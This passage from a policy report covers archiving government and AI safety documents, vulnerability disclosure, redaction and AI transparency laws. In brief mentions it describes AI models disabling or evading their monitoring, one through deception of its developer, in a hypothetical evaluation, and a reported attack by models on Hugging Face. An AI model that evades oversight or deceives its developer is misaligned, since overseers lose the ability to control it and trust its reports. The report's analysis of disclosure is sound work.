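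One archive isn't enough. According to Edwards (2026), the Internet Archive holds over 210 petabytes (210 million gigabytes) of unique data in the San Francisco Bay Area and copies material to a second data centre in Vancouver. The Canadian copy helps protect against an earthquake, and perhaps against American court orders. But in October 2024 hackers knocked the archive offline for several days, and nobody could consult its old web pages.

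The leaked climate draft is safer because two universities hold copies. Stanford's library catalogued its copy as *Climate science special report* (Wuebbles, Fahey and Hibbard, 2017), with *The New York Times* as the publisher. The University of Nebraska has its copy under the title *Climate Science Special Report* (U.S. Global Change Research Program, 2017). The universities have separate lawyers, budgets and computer systems, though both are in the United States.

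People needed archived copies of the published climate reports after the government's climate research website went offline on 30 June 2025. Inside Climate News' *An Important Archive of Congressionally-Mandated Climate Change Reports Just Went Dark* shows that the Internet Archive had captured the site's home page early that day. The administration promised to put the assessments back online and then changed its mind, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration reverses its promise to publish key climate reports online* (2025).

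All five assessments survived. Three weeks after the site went offline, RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, posted links to them and saved its own copies. Saving copies was sensible because several of the links led to the library of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a government agency whose head also answers to the president.

### Saving government websites and data

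The largest organised attempt to archive a government before it changes hands is the End of Term Web Archive, in which libraries and other groups have copied US government websites around every presidential election since 2004. For the 2024 election, six institutions collected 2.29 petabytes of compressed data from September 2024 to April 2025 (Alam and Phillips, 2026, *End of Term 2024 Dataset*). The 2020 collection was 266 terabytes, less than an eighth of that, and the 2004 collection was 6.42 terabytes (Alam and Phillips, 2026, *End of Term Datasets*).

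These totals are a poor measure of how much of the government the archive has captured, because one long video can take up as much space as thousands of reports. Mark Graham, who directs the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, attributes the growth partly to the team's experience and partly to agencies putting more material online (Internet Archive, *Update on the 2024/2025 End of Term Web Archive*, 2025). With two-thirds of the work done, the collection contained more than 100 million unique web pages.

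The project doesn't depend on a single owner. The team is placing copies with Amazon's cloud service and on Filecoin, a network that spreads files across many storage companies. The partners are also very different from each other. The Library of Congress had been a partner since 2008 but left in mid-2024. The biggest contributor that year was Archive Team, which the End of Term Web Archive calls "a loose collective of rogue archivists". Such a group may be harder to fund than a national library, but a government also has less power to tell it what to do.

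Crawlers copy ordinary pages well but databases badly. If a page has a search box, the crawler saves only the empty box because it has no search terms to enter. The records behind it, which may number in the millions, appear only when someone searches for them. Interactive maps and calculators also fail when copied because they run partly on the agency's server. Webrecorder, one of the End of Term partners, concentrates on interactive sites and has rebuilt some as separate working copies, according to University at Buffalo's *Government Information Data Rescue*.

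Other volunteers copied government datasets directly. In *Preserving Public U.S. Federal Data* (2025), Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab announced a collection of these datasets, which it signs digitally so that users can check that a copy is the one the lab made. The lab's *Data.gov Archive Search* lists 311,604 datasets copied from Data.gov, the government's catalogue of public data. At 17.9 terabytes, they are under 1% of the size of the 2024 web archive, but they are probably worth more to many researchers.

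The Data Rescue Project, which data librarians helped to found, works through individual agencies. By March 2026, its more than 500 volunteers had saved over 2,000 datasets from more than 90 government offices, according to Kellam (2026), one of its founders. An article that beSpacific carried as *The race to save US government datasets before they're deleted* reports that by late April the project had saved more than 3,000 items, some of them whole websites or databases, and that people had downloaded them more than 18,900 times.

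Data Rescue Project's *Current Efforts* reports that datasets have been more challenging than web pages, "especially data embedded in databases". Volunteers also have to save the documentation, because a column of numbers headed "Q17b" is useless without the questionnaire.

Volunteers can restore a removed resource faster if they have prepared in advance. When the government removed one environmental resource, a coalition called the Public Environmental Data Partners had it working again within 48 hours, according to *Women saving federal climate data*. The coalition had formed in November 2024, before the new president took office. But a restored tool immediately starts to go out of date unless somebody keeps collecting the data. If an agency stops measuring air pollution, volunteers can preserve only the readings it has already taken.

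AI findings have the same weakness. A system card is usually a single file that anyone can save in seconds. The test logs, scoring software and model are much more useful for checking a result, but they are either private or too complicated for a crawler to save. An archive might keep the sentence "the model succeeded in 11 of 40 attempts" for a century but nothing that would let a reader check the count. Tern should therefore deposit its logs, with any dangerous details removed, alongside the report.

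### The tobacco documents library

Researchers have kept making new findings from the tobacco library at the University of California, San Francisco, long after its first documents arrived. The library began with leaked Brown & Williamson papers, which the company demanded back, suing the university in 1995. The courts refused to order their return, and the library put them on the internet that July. Only six months earlier, the university had given in to a drug company's legal threat over Dong's paper, so unusual courage can't explain the different outcome. In the tobacco case, a judge ruled, and newspapers and politicians already had copies, which made returning the papers fairly pointless.

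The collection grew much larger after 1998, when the big American cigarette companies settled lawsuits by the states and agreed to put millions of internal documents on their own websites. The settlement required them to maintain those sites only until 2010, although a judge later extended the deadline. The university copied the documents into its own library, which now has more than 14 million documents from the industry and can stay open without the companies' cooperation.

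Researchers have used the library of tobacco company documents to recover results that the companies never published. During the 1980s, Philip Morris ran animal experiments at a laboratory in Germany on sidestream smoke, which drifts from the burning end of a cigarette and makes up most of the smoke that bystanders breathe. Suzaynn Schick and Stanton Glantz pieced the results together from the documents in 2005. In the experiments, fresh sidestream smoke was about four times as toxic per gram, when inhaled, as the smoke that smokers draw through the cigarette. That evidence would have been useful in the arguments over smoke-free workplaces in the 1980s and 1990s.

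The people who gave the library its documents didn't have to know about that finding. A lawyer looking for proof of fraud and a toxicologist looking for dose measurements read the same boxes differently, and full-text search let people look for things that the original lawsuits had not addressed. The university has since added papers from other industries, including the PFAS documents that revealed what DuPont and 3M knew.

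AI has no comparable library yet, because the tobacco library was filled through lawsuits and few lawsuits have forced AI developers to hand over their safety research. If some do, the court or the settlement will have to make the documents public, as the 1998 agreement did. Otherwise the parties may settle privately and return or destroy them. A future library could also hold only what the companies wrote down and kept.

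### Tracking changes to AI documents

When METR updated its review, it kept the old version available. If a developer doesn't do this when it edits a system card or safety policy on its website, outsiders have to compare versions themselves. A tracking program can help by saving the page at regular intervals and marking the sentences that differ. On 5 September 2026, the commercial tracker ConductAtlas (2026) reported that several system cards had disappeared from the list on OpenAI's safety page. ConductAtlas also displays the earlier text, which included the cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and several versions of GPT-5.

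All the cards were still available after OpenAI shortened the list, but readers had to click a new "Load more" button to see some of them. ConductAtlas rated the change as low in severity. An automatic comparison can detect that text has moved, but a person has to look at the page to find out whether it matters. The redesign might cause one small problem, because simple crawlers don't press buttons and may miss documents that appear only after a click.

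In March 2025 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a set of voluntary safety commitments the company had made under President Biden. Anthropic hadn't announced the removal, which came weeks after Trump took office. When journalists asked, the company said that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section about them to its website. Without a saved copy of the page, the Midas Project would have had only someone's memory as evidence that the commitments had been there.

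Policies with version numbers are easier to follow. The Midas Project's *How Anthropic's AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark* (2025) criticizes last-minute changes that it says weakened Anthropic's main safety policy. Anthropic numbers and dates the versions of that policy, so people who disagree about whether the changes were justified don't have to argue about what it used to say.

The Midas Project keeps a dashboard called Watchtower, which lists changes to the major companies' safety policies and what the group regards as violations. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that the companies are writing the standards they then grade themselves by. The Midas Project is a campaigning organisation, so readers should check its interpretation. The edits themselves are easier to check, because anyone can look up the old page in an independent archive.

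Comparing versions of a document won't reveal a change to a model if the company doesn't update the document. To detect such changes, researchers have to repeat the same test over time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that repeatedly asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek about more than 400 social issues and records when they refuse to answer. They found that it could detect changes in company policy, including unannounced ones. An evaluator could do the same with safety tests on released models. If a model refused to help with a dangerous task in March and agreed in June, the March system card would be out of date even if its text hadn't changed.

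### Removal requests and missing documents

Archived copies can still be removed from public view. Website owners can ask the Internet Archive to exclude their pages, and when it agrees, it also hides the copies it has already made. Copyright holders can send legal demands for removal. US government reports are relatively safe from these demands because works by federal employees have no copyright in the United States, but a developer normally owns the copyright in its system cards. An archive might win in court by arguing that keeping the cards is fair use, but a small nonprofit may take down a file to avoid paying for the case, so a copy in a university library with its own lawyers is worth having.

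An independent organization that holds a copy may also later remove it. The National Academies had helped to protect the climate report in 2017, but in August 2026 they removed a chapter on climate science from the web version of a manual for judges (Zraick, 2026, *Top Science Body Deletes Climate Chapter From Judges' Manual*). They said that questions about how the chapter was written called for an independent review. That may be a good reason, or they may have been responding to pressure. At least they announced and explained the removal, and the chapter had been public since the previous year, so readers who had saved it could judge for themselves. The Academies' report *Corrections and Retractions*, published the same year, had recommended that journals handle such notices more transparently and consistently.

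An archive could not have preserved most of the suppressed findings in earlier sections, because they were never public. No crawler could have captured DeNoble's data before Philip Morris removed it, and none can capture the evaluations that CAISSI has withheld since June 2026. An archive can help only if someone publishes the findings at least once, even if the page stays up for just an afternoon. In that time, strangers could also copy any attack instructions that Tern has left in by accident.

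## Findings that are dangerous to publish in full

Nobody can withdraw a report once other people have copied it. This is a serious problem if the report includes instructions for an attack, and it is the best argument employers and governments have for secrecy.

### What the hazard argument supports

The argument has four premises:

1. The finding includes a method that somebody could use to do serious harm.
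2. The people who would use the method don't already have it and wouldn't soon work it out.
3. Publishing the method would help them more than it would help the people trying to stop them.
4. Leaving the method out of the report will actually keep it from them.

If all four are true, the author should leave the method out for as long as they stay true.

The reasons for withholding dangerous details don't always hold. Attackers may already know the method. Moshirnia's *No Security Through Obscurity* quotes an 1853 reply to the fear that writing about locks would train burglars: rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". That argument is more convincing for professional burglars than for someone who wants to make a virus but has never worked in a laboratory. Defenders may also need the details more than attackers do, since it is hard to block an attack you can't recognise. And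 cutting a passage achieves little if thirty people already have the draft.

Even when all the premises are true, they justify withholding only the method. Reporting that Marlow's model can coach a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure doesn't reveal the procedure, so the report is of little use to an attacker but very useful to a legislator or an insurer. The argument therefore doesn't normally justify hiding that a problem exists or how bad it is, so it can't support a pause as broad as the one the US government imposed on CAISI's model reviews.

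Sometimes even announcing that a flaw exists is risky, because knowing that something is possible can save an attacker a lot of work. If Tern announces that a single phrase switches off Marlow's safeguards, thousands of people will start guessing the phrase, and one of them may find it that evening. That is a good reason to wait a few weeks while Marlow fixes the problem, but not to stay silent permanently.

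### Deadlines for software flaws

Computer security researchers face this problem constantly, and most of them handle it with coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, has one of the best-known versions. Google Project Zero (2019) sets out the steps:

1. The team privately sends the vendor a detailed report, which states a deadline of 90 days.
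2. The vendor writes a fix and releases it to users.
3. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team waits 30 days after the fix so that users can install it, then publishes the technical details.
4. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway. It may allow 14 extra days if the vendor commits to releasing a fix within them.

Unlike Betty Dong's sponsor under her contract, the vendor can't block publication by not replying. Google's researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Under that arrangement, the only one Project Zero calls "coordinated disclosure," many fixes took over six months and some never came.

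Vendors have mostly met the deadline. By July 2025, 95 of 2,131 flaws had become public without a patch. The team had extended a deadline only ten times, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. Schoen (2022) reports that vendors took an average of 67 days to fix a flaw in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021, down from about 80 a few years earlier. In 2021 only one fix missed both the deadline and the grace period.

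These averages come from small numbers of flaws. Project Zero's researchers choose what to examine, so easier targets could explain some of the improvement. Some vendors also prioritize Project Zero's reports over reports without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from handling other people's bug reports more slowly.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws from many sources and estimated that disclosure makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if undisclosed flaws each had a 1% chance of being patched per day, half would have a patch after 69 days. If disclosure raised that chance to 2.4%, half would have a patch after 29 days.

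That estimate depends on adjusting properly for severity. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code, 2016) plotted the study's data without any adjustment and found that publicly disclosed flaws took longer to patch than privately disclosed ones. A likely reason is that researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first. The evidence that deadlines speed up patching is still fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

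### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw about a week after reporting it. According to Willis (2025), the notice names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. The main aim is to help companies that build on other companies' software. For example, a phone maker may not know that its chip supplier has a fix that the phone maker should be passing on to customers.

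In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) had mixed feelings about the change. One drawback is that Google's notices omit a flaw's severity, so readers may worry too much or too little. Another is that Google competes with many of the companies it names.

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page includes flaws in Google's own products. On 3 November 2026, it listed six flaws that were past their deadline and still unfixed. Five were in Android and Pixel products, and Google had known about two of those since 17 March. The 57 flaws listed as closed had taken an average of 48 days, but that average leaves out the slow cases that are still open. Outsiders can work all this out from the page without learning anything useful for an attack.

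AI is weakening the case for the 90-day period. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand argues that a researcher who finds a flaw can no longer assume that nobody else has found it. Attackers can also use a language model to work out the flaw from the patch, so allowing 30 days to install the patch looks risky. Some open-source developers have stopped waiting to release fixes. In a discussion that included Greg KH's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), the developer Willy Tarreau wrote that he had predicted the end of embargoes and now just removes unneeded details from the notes that accompany his fixes. Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) shares an article that calls on governments and vendors to coordinate repairs and invest in automating them.

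All this weakens the case for keeping software flaws secret for long, because attackers are more likely to find them independently. But it is no safer to describe a flaw that hasn't been fixed.

### Why dangerous capabilities are different

A publication deadline works well for some flaws in AI models. In 2023 researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November.

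A trick that works on one company's model often works on others. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and many co-authors proposed that researchers report AI flaws on a standard form, and that a shared centre pass the reports to every affected developer. They also want legal protection for the researchers. Lawfare explains that anti-hacking laws often fail to distinguish good-faith research from crime.

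A dangerous capability is harder to fix than a flaw like this. Suppose Marlow's model can give accurate instructions for making a pathogen more harmful. Marlow can train the model to refuse, but someone who finds a way round the refusal may still be able to get the instructions. If Marlow has let people download the model, it can't change their copies.

The instructions also stay dangerous after Marlow has done all it can. Details of a software flaw lose most of their value to attackers once users have installed the patch, but a correct laboratory protocol works just as well without the model that wrote it. If Tern published the protocol on day 90 because Marlow had missed a deadline, it would endanger everyone else to punish Marlow.

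A deadline can still apply to the rest of the finding. Tern could give Marlow 90 days to improve its safeguards, then publish the result and its severity without the protocol, whether or not Marlow was ready.

### The Volkswagen car keys

In 2012 three researchers, Flavio Garcia in Birmingham and Roel Verdult and Barış Ege in Nijmegen, studied Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that the car must detect before its engine will start. Volkswagen, Audi, Fiat, Honda and Volvo all used it. In November the researchers told the chip's manufacturer that they had found serious weaknesses, and they planned to publish at a conference the following August.

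Volkswagen heard about the paper in May 2013 and sued. On 25 June, Justice Birss of the High Court in London issued an interim injunction that stopped the researchers from publishing key sections.

Volkswagen argued that the paper would help thieves steal millions of cars. The dispute was mainly about the chip's secret algorithm, which the researchers had extracted from a device that anyone could buy for about €1,000. The judge thought the device's maker had probably obtained the algorithm improperly and the researchers should have realised this. He acknowledged the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars", as Communications of the ACM reports.

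In *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015) explain that they started the project because police told them cars were disappearing and nobody knew how. The police suspected that thieves already had devices for getting past the chip. The paper also contained advice for defenders. One of its three attacks took half an hour, and owners with the right equipment could block it themselves by changing a setting on the chip. Carmakers could prevent another by choosing less predictable keys. The third exploited the algorithm's basic design, and only a new design would stop it.

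The computer scientist Ed Felten sided with the researchers in Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* (2013). He thought the companies mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment, and that the ban would withhold the most useful part of the paper, its diagnosis of what had gone wrong. A reader replied with passages from the judgment. The judge had written that he would not hesitate to refuse an injunction meant to save Volkswagen embarrassment, and that the researchers could still say they had derived the algorithm and that an attack existed. The researchers had refused to remove the one definition that two of the companies objected to.

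So the court distinguished the existence of the problem from the method, as the hazard argument requires. The order's weakness was that it ran "until further notice". Verdult spoke at the conference in August 2013 without describing the flaw. Negotiations took more than a year, according to The Independent's *Car-hacking scandal*, and the paper came out in August 2015. Professional Security reports that Volkswagen agreed to publication on condition that the researchers remove one sentence.

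The published paper describes the algorithm in full and still says that fixing it would require a complete redesign. So the two-year delay allowed time for some repairs but didn't solve the problem that had seemed to justify it. If the paper was safe to publish in 2015 with one sentence missing, a similar cut might have been enough in 2013.

While they were banned from publishing their paper, Verdult and colleagues published a hash of it to prove its contents. The version that later came out is missing a sentence, so readers can't check it against the hash. A researcher who expects cuts should publish a separate commitment for each section, so that a deletion in one section leaves the others verifiable.

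### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people. By 2011 there were fewer than 600 confirmed human cases, but more than half of those patients had died. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

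The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never recommended this before. Its advice was not binding, but the journals were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them.

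Supporters of the cuts pointed out that a flu pandemic could kill millions of people and that nobody can protect the human population from a virus in 90 days, the way a company can patch software. Only a few laboratories needed the full methods.

Opponents replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds and poultry, and that other scientists had to be able to check the results. Fouchier had already presented his findings at a conference, and many people had seen the manuscripts, so it may have been too late for secrecy.

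The plan for restricted access was hard to put into practice. Officials would have had to decide who qualified, in which countries, and how to stop recipients from passing the details on. US export controls and freedom of information law made this harder. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that no such system could be ready soon, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

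The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts and new information. Fouchier had clarified that his virus was less lethal than people had assumed, and that ferrets which caught it through the air did not die. The board voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the main part of Fouchier's. One dissenting member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had biased the meeting towards that result. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send *Science* the final text. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

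People still disagree about whether this was the right decision. The absence of a disaster since then doesn't prove that publication was safe, because the feared event was always unlikely in any one year. But the dispute shows how hard it is to set up restricted access after the dangerous paper exists. It also shows the benefit of giving the full text to outside readers twice, since some changed their minds when they learned more.

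### A test for a redaction

A redaction is reasonable if it meets five conditions, most of which at least one side failed to meet in these cases.

1. **The report gives a reason for the cut.** "Security" is too vague. "This passage would let someone start a car without its key" can be checked and disputed.
2. **The cut is as small as possible.** Volkswagen eventually accepted the loss of one sentence, after two years in which the researchers could not publish whole sections.
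3. **Somebody independent reads the full text.** This person needs enough technical knowledge to judge the danger, and must not answer to whoever asked for the cut. METR does something close to this when it reviews Anthropic's redactions.
4. **A note tells readers whether the cut affects the conclusion.** If it does, readers know that they are taking part of the argument on trust.
5. **The cut has a review date.** On that date, someone has to release the passage or give a fresh reason for keeping it back.

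When a review date passes without a review, the safer default for a laboratory protocol is to keep the passage secret but announce that the review is overdue. Project Zero, by contrast, publishes the details of a software flaw if nobody acts by its deadline.

Someone acting in bad faith can still abuse the test, for example by choosing a friendly reader or renewing the same reason every six months. But they have to do it publicly and under their own name, which is riskier for them than a quiet veto.

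### One evaluation in three versions

Suppose Tern tests whether Marlow's model helps people without scientific training to plan dangerous biological work. Tern recruits 60 volunteers and sets them tasks that resemble dangerous work but involve a harmless microbe. Twelve of the 30 volunteers who have the model's help produce a workable plan, compared with 3 of the 30 who have only a search engine. Tern also finds four ways around the model's safeguards.

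Tern writes three versions of the findings, because publishing them in full would be reckless but withholding them entirely would leave Marlow's customers unaware that the model had quadrupled the success rate.

| Content | Public | Vetted researchers | Government and Marlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, date and design of the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result: 12 of 30 against 3 of 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
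| Tasks and scoring rules | Summary | In full | In full |
| Volunteers' conversations with the model | No | With the key technical steps removed | In full |
| Ways round the safeguards | Number and severity | General type | In full |
| Reason and review date for each cut | Yes | Yes | Not needed |

The vetted researchers can check whether Tern scored the plans fairly and whether the tasks resemble dangerous work. They should be free to disagree with Tern publicly. Otherwise their involvement would lend Tern credibility even if they thought it was wrong. A university or scientific academy could choose them under published rules before the test begins. Marlow shouldn't choose them, because it would be tempted to leave out its critics.

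Marlow needs the full text because it can't repair its safeguards without knowing how they failed. The government version should go to a few named officials who can assess the danger and check that Marlow responds. Other readers don't get the key technical steps, because the risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If 50 people have a document and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will leak it that year.

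Suppose Marlow asks for three cuts, one of which is the exact wording that got round its safeguards. This cut easily passes the test, because the wording would help an attacker and the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Tern agrees to review the cut after six months.

Marlow also wants to withhold its name until it has repaired the safeguards. Tern could reasonably agree to 30 days, since naming the model would let people know which one to try to exploit. After that, customers need to know which product the warning is about.

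Finally, Marlow wants to replace "12 of 30" with "some", arguing that the number might encourage misuse. The independent reader should reject this change, because nobody can use the success rate to make a pathogen, and without it readers can't judge how much the model helped. Tern should publish the public version on the agreed date, even if officials are still studying their version.

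## Laws that require publication or reporting

Most of the protections so far work only if Marlow agrees to them. A law can force Marlow to disclose a finding, but people use the word "disclosure" for three different legal duties. A duty to publish puts information on the public record. A duty to report sends it to a regulator, who may keep it secret. A duty to answer requests usually binds only government bodies, and it makes a document public only if somebody asks for it and no exemption applies.

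The American state laws require AI companies to report safety incidents to a state office, which doesn't have to release the reports to people who request them. Readers can therefore easily mistake a headline about companies having to disclose their safety incidents for news that the public will see the reports.

### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI safety, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces its text. The law covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

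These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk and what they do about the results. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. The summary can go in the system card.

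Other information goes to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Large developers send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and all frontier developers report critical safety incidents. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests because, according to the legislature, releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of how a model escaped, but the exemption also covers the incident's date and the company's name. From January 2027 the office will produce an annual report containing only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

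New York and Illinois copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives companies less time to report an incident, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly audit. The EU's AI Act instead sets general duties for the most capable models, and companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

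| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published to everyone | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments for each new model | As in California | As in California, plus the audit report | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to deal with serious risks |
| Publication deadline | Release of the model; 30 days for framework changes | As in California | As in California; 30 days after receiving the audit report | Release of the model for the training summary; no fixed date for the rest |
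| Sent in confidence | Incident reports and internal-use risk summaries, to the Office of Emergency Services | The same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The same, to the emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General | Full framework, model reports and incident reports, to the EU AI Office |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
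| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and anything another law protects | As in California | As in California | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
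| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, from January 2027 | No, from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Yes, with fines since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

The three state laws have a good rule on redactions. A developer that cuts something from a published document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. But trade secrets are an acceptable reason, and nobody outside the company has to approve a cut.

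The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. New York's legislature originally passed fines ten times higher than those in the final act, which the governor negotiated and signed in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

### Whether "11 of 40" would come out

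Suppose Marlow is a large developer and releases the model that switched off its monitoring in 11 of Tern's 40 attempts. SB 53 requires Marlow to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework. If the framework includes Tern's test, Marlow has to report the result in some form, although it might write only "some attempts". If the framework leaves the test out, Marlow can probably just mention that Tern was involved.

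If Marlow keeps the model for internal use, it doesn't have to publish anything about the model. The state would get a confidential summary of any risk assessment Marlow carried out.

The result isn't a critical safety incident either. Under the state laws, a model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring counts as one only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. This excludes findings from the tests most likely to reveal the problem early. The other categories all require death, injury or catastrophic harm.

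The rule that helps Tern most prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Marlow could leave Tern's test out of its system card, but it would take a legal risk if it also wrote that its monitoring was reliable.

The definition of an incident also leaves doubt about what companies must report. For example, it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to notify the state of its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because that probably depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI and how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe. The law didn't require OpenAI to publish a report in either case. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI nevertheless published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published their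 own analysis the same day. The public learned far more than the law guarantees, and another company might disclose less.

New York could close part of this gap. Its AI office can consider additional publication requirements, including for information about incidents after they happen.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's annual audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The audit requirement makes a developer publish a document that someone else has written and that includes any material failures to comply.

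The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted versions of the published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer then redacts the auditor's report before publishing it. The state's emergency agency and Attorney General have a right to only the redacted version, so they can't check whether the cuts were necessary. Under the EU's code, the regulator normally gets the full text.

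The bigger limitation is that the auditor checks compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and publication, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework can pass. Tern asked whether Marlow's monitoring works, but the auditor might only need to check whether Marlow did what it had promised.

### Enforcement and federal override

No developer is publicly known to have paid a fine under any of these laws. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, so the Midas Project couldn't take the dispute to court itself.

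The EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, and in serious cases it can ask a company to withdraw a model from the market. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's website, reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". These talks may well fix problems faster than a lawsuit would, but outsiders may never learn what the problems were.

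The state laws also face opposition from the federal government. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Illinois passed its law despite the order, which can't override state laws without an act of Congress or a court ruling.

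Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws conflict. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are already similar enough to amount to a national standard. The table supports DWT's view, at least for publication. All three states would let companies meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state approves it. The danger for the public record is that a federal law could override the state duties to publish and require only confidential reporting.

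### Rules for governments

Governments can also commit themselves to publishing. Under Britain's 2015 publication protocol for government social research, departments should publish results promptly, normally within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version. A minister who dislikes a result is therefore not supposed to delay it until a better moment.

But the 12 weeks start only when officials agree that the report is final, so they can delay publication by continuing to ask for changes. The protocol also depends on people knowing that the research exists. In 2016 Stephen Sedley, a retired judge, led an inquiry for the charity Sense about Science into delayed government research. It found that only 4 of 24 departments kept a database of the research they had commissioned. The AI Security Institute's technical tests aren't social research, so the protocol doesn't cover most of the AI safety findings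 this report is about.

American agencies have scientific integrity policies, which typically forbid officials from suppressing or distorting research for political reasons. The Biden administration strengthened them, and in 2023 the White House issued a model policy for agencies to adapt. In May 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It required agencies to go back to the policies in force on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden took office, until they wrote new ones.

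The 2025 order would help the public record if agencies followed its calls for science that is transparent, open about uncertainty and accepting of negative results. But it puts a senior appointee chosen by the head of the agency in charge of alleged violations, and at NASA the people who interfered were political appointees. An administration can also rewrite the order, so it is weak protection against that administration.

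### How freedom of information works

Anyone can ask a US agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The agency has 20 working days to respond, though many agencies take much longer. It must release what it finds unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if only part of a document is exempt, it must release the rest. If it refuses, the requester can appeal and then sue. In court, the agency usually has to supply a Vaughn index, which lists the withheld documents and the reason for withholding each one.

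FOIA covers existing records held by federal agencies. Private companies don't have to answer requests, so nobody could use it to get Marlow's internal tests from Marlow. But if Tern sent its report to the federal agency that helped pay for it, a journalist could ask the agency for a copy. A journalist could also ask for every evaluation that CAISSI has finished since June 2026, without knowing which models it tested.

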